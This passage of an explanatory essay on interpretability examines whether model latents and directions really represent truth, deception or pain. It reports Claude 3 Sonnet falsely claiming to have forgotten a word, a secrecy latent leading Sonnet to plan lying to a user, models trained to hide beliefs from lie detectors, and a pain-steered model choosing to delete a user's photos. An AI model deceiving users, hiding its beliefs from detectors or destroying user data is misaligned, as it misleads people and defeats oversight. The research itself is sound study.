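Neither line includes the concept of deception. A model could therefore deceive someone while a latent for that concept stayed inactive, and the latent could be very active while the model honestly summarised a spy novel. Chalmers makes the same point about a latent labelled "sycophancy", since one can flatter someone without having the concept of flattery.

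He thinks current methods are better at identifying concepts than attitudes. Training a probe requires examples whose correct answers researchers already know, but nobody has an independent record of a model's goals. An SAE could have latents for some propositions, but not for every proposition a model might represent.

It is hard to establish that a model has a particular belief or goal, as an experiment by Templeton and colleagues illustrates. When a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had, although a transformer cannot do this. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the researchers held this latent at twice its normal maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and said that it couldn't forget it. Steering a latent for openness and honesty also led to an accurate answer. But the original answer was a lie only if Sonnet represented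 forgetting as impossible when it gave that answer, and the steering does not show that it did. Another of their experiments provides better evidence of a goal, whatever the steered latent is labelled, because steering a latent for secrecy led Sonnet to write out a plan to lie to the user.

### Testing lie detectors

To train a probe to detect lies, researchers need replies they are confident are lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. A reply counts as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This gives some evidence of both a belief that the answer is false and a goal of deceiving. However, a probe trained on these replies might detect the instruction to deceive rather than the lie. Testing each probe on types of lie that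 were not in its training data, as the study does, is a useful check.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ran a harder test on 13 models trained to hide beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning. Across 31 models, four detectors all worked better on prompt-induced lies when the model was more capable. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. SAEs may not help much. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE latents with ordinary activations in Gemma 2 27B and found no clear improvement in detecting deception.

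### Deception latents and claims of experience

The best-known argument based on latents labelled as deception is about consciousness. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered latents in Llama 3.3 70B that had labels about deception or role play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". They told the model to focus on its own focusing and keep feeding its output back into its input, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly.

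In each trial, Berg and colleagues steered two to four latents together. Llama claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the latents, and in 16% when they amplified them. If such claims were role play, one would expect amplifying role play to produce more of them. They therefore suggest that, at face value, the models may be role-playing when they deny having experiences. They also steered the latents on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. The average truthfulness score was 0.44 with suppression and 0.20 with amplification, which they take as a sign that the latents track honesty in general.

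This argument holds only if the latents control whether Llama says what it believes and Llama has a belief about its own consciousness. If Llama believed that it was not conscious, making it more deceptive should have produced more claims of consciousness. If the latents only represent deception as a topic, amplifying them might make the conversation seem to be about trickery, and a cautious denial might then be a likely continuation. The two TruthfulQA scores alone also do not show that suppression makes Llama more honest than usual, because amplification could account for the whole difference by making its answers worse.

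A rival explanation is that suppressing the latents weakens a trained script for denying consciousness. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) examined 115 models and concluded that developers train models to deny being conscious. Berg and colleagues reply that the same steering produced no claims of experience after other prompts, including a question about consciousness with no preparation. It also had little effect on violent, sexual or other content that models learn to avoid. These results count against a general loosening of trained restrictions or a general tendency to say yes, but they don't rule out a separate script for consciousness that is easier to disrupt after a long passage of self-reference.

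*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) prefers another possibility, which Berg and colleagues had already raised. The model may imitate the way people describe their experiences without representing this as a performance. It could then claim to be conscious without activating the deception latents. This would explain why the claims continue when researchers suppress those latents, but not why amplifying the latents nearly stops the claims.

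One way to test the label would be to ask Llama whether a thermostat is conscious, using the same prompt and steering. If suppressing the latents made it say yes, they would seem to affect how readily it attributes consciousness, whether or not it is being honest. Any result would also need repeating in other models, because the researchers steered only Llama.

### Finding a pain direction

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) first checked latents that already had labels. Seven of the latents they selected in three models had labels about pain. They compared the latents' activity on painful and non-painful sentences in 15 ways, and only one of the seven was active in any comparison. Yet the models completed all 20 sentences about physical pain with the word "Pain", so they evidently had information about pain that the researchers did not locate by using the labels.

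The researchers then looked for a direction instead. They wrote 200 short descriptions ending in "I feel:". Half described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half were controls, which described fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations or neutral facts. The direction was the difference between the averages of the two halves:

v = (mean activation on pain) − (mean activation on controls)

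They also removed from v the main directions in which the controls varied. In 25 open models, the resulting vector separated pain from the controls with an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00 on sentences not used to build it. Sentences about injuries described as painless scored well below sentences about felt pain, but above the other controls.

Much of the representation of pain is common to other unpleasant states. When the researchers built all the directions by comparison with neutral sentences, the pain direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.58 with fear and 0.77 with negative emotion. Their original pain direction had similarities of only 0.12 and 0.21, partly because they had subtracted controls that included fear and negative emotion.

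### The same tests on word vectors

Barenholtz repeated the tests on static word vectors, as he did for places and dates. These vectors separated pain from the controls with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.88. They also put painless injuries below felt pain and showed the same rise in similarity to fear. They did worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.71. Most of the evidence from separating sentences is therefore available without a language model, though language models do have an advantage.

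Barenholtz's comparison does not cover the experiments in which researchers steered a model or gave it choices, since word vectors produce no behaviour. It also leaves out a test on 420 conversations, in which Tagliabue and colleagues compared conversations where the user insulted, dismissed or otherwise mistreated the model with others where the user described their own suffering. The mistreatment conversations scored on average 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction. When the team later ran this test on four sets of word vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30, so averaged word associations don't explain the result.

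But "pain" is a poor label for the direction, because its recall is low. In the conversations, users' physical pain, such as a broken arm or a kidney stone, scored lowest of all 21 categories, below small talk. "The model's own pain" would fit better, but so would "hostility towards whoever speaks next". The difference remained when the researchers swapped the roles, so that the user was about to reply, and when they gave the model characters such as a nurse or a talking teapot. It shrank considerably when the words were dialogue in a novel. The researchers do not claim to know whose pain, if anyone's, the direction represents.

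*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested the same 20 insults and threats with different targets. Those aimed at the assistant scored clearly higher than those aimed at a coworker or the user in only 3 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers and 15 of Qwen 2.5 32B's 64. In the last layer of every model tested, harm to other people scored higher than harm to the assistant. First-person pain moved the activations about twice as far along the direction as third-person pain did, so the direction does not simply detect pain as a topic. The label "harm to me" may be correct, but only in a limited set of layers.

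### What steering towards pain does

When Tagliabue and colleagues added the direction to models that were completing neutral sentences, the models moved from vague discomfort to statements such as "I am a failure", and hardly ever mentioned a body. Ferrara counted words in Llama 3.1 8B's completions. At about the original strength, 9 out of 10 contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". None of the 160 completions, across all directions and strengths, mentioned physical pain. Someone who labelled the direction by its effects would probably choose "worthlessness".

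Tagliabue and colleagues trained a version of Qwen 2.5 32B to stop denying that it had feelings, then had it choose between two buttons. The table shows how often it chose to delete a user's poems and photos of their children.

| Alternative button | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Turns on a desk lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
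| Deletes the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

The difference between pain and sadness is clear when the alternative is a lamp, and much smaller when the alternative does nothing. Ferrara found a similar difference with the lamp in the ordinary Qwen model, so the extra training did not cause it.

It is less clear that the direction works like pain. Animals in pain often seek relief, but the steered model pressed a free pain-relief button 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model. When asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model gave the harmful one as both answers on 52% of prompts, so its choices don't establish a preference for harm. Tagliabue and colleagues interpret the choices as a breakdown in the model's usual avoidance of harm, and mention passive despair as one kind of pain that might produce this behaviour.

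There is little evidence that the direction has these effects at its natural strength. In 560 choices across 140 conversations in which users mistreated it, the unsteered model never chose to delete the photos, although the direction was active. Removing the direction did not visibly change the replies of 24 of the 25 models, but this is weak evidence against an effect because those replies already showed no distress. Harding requires that a network use the information it carries, and the evidence for this comes from strong steering, not ordinary conversation.

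A model's failure to mention a state is poor evidence that the state is absent. Ferrara steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards pain and then asked it what had changed. The model did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials, yet a probe could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly when the model began its report. After further training, the model could also report which direction had been active. Even if the direction represents pain, the model may only be representing it, as a novelist does, without being in pain.

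### The three labels compared

| Label | Evidence from inputs | Evidence from effects | Rival labels still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Probes separate true from false statements, but some reverse on negated sentences or fail on other kinds of lie | Shifting the direction makes a model treat false statements as true | "Goes together", "widely believed", or a separate kind of truth for each domain |
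| Deception | Probes detect lies that a prompt induced, but do much worse on models trained to hide beliefs | Suppressing the latents gives more claims of experience and more truthful answers than amplifying them | Deceit or role play as a subject, an instruction to deceive, or a trained denial |
| Pain | The direction separates pain from controls in 25 models, though word vectors do much of this too; it responds to mistreatment more than to users' suffering | Steering produces talk of worthlessness and destructive choices, but no search for relief | Worthlessness, a wider kind of distress, or hostility towards whoever speaks next |
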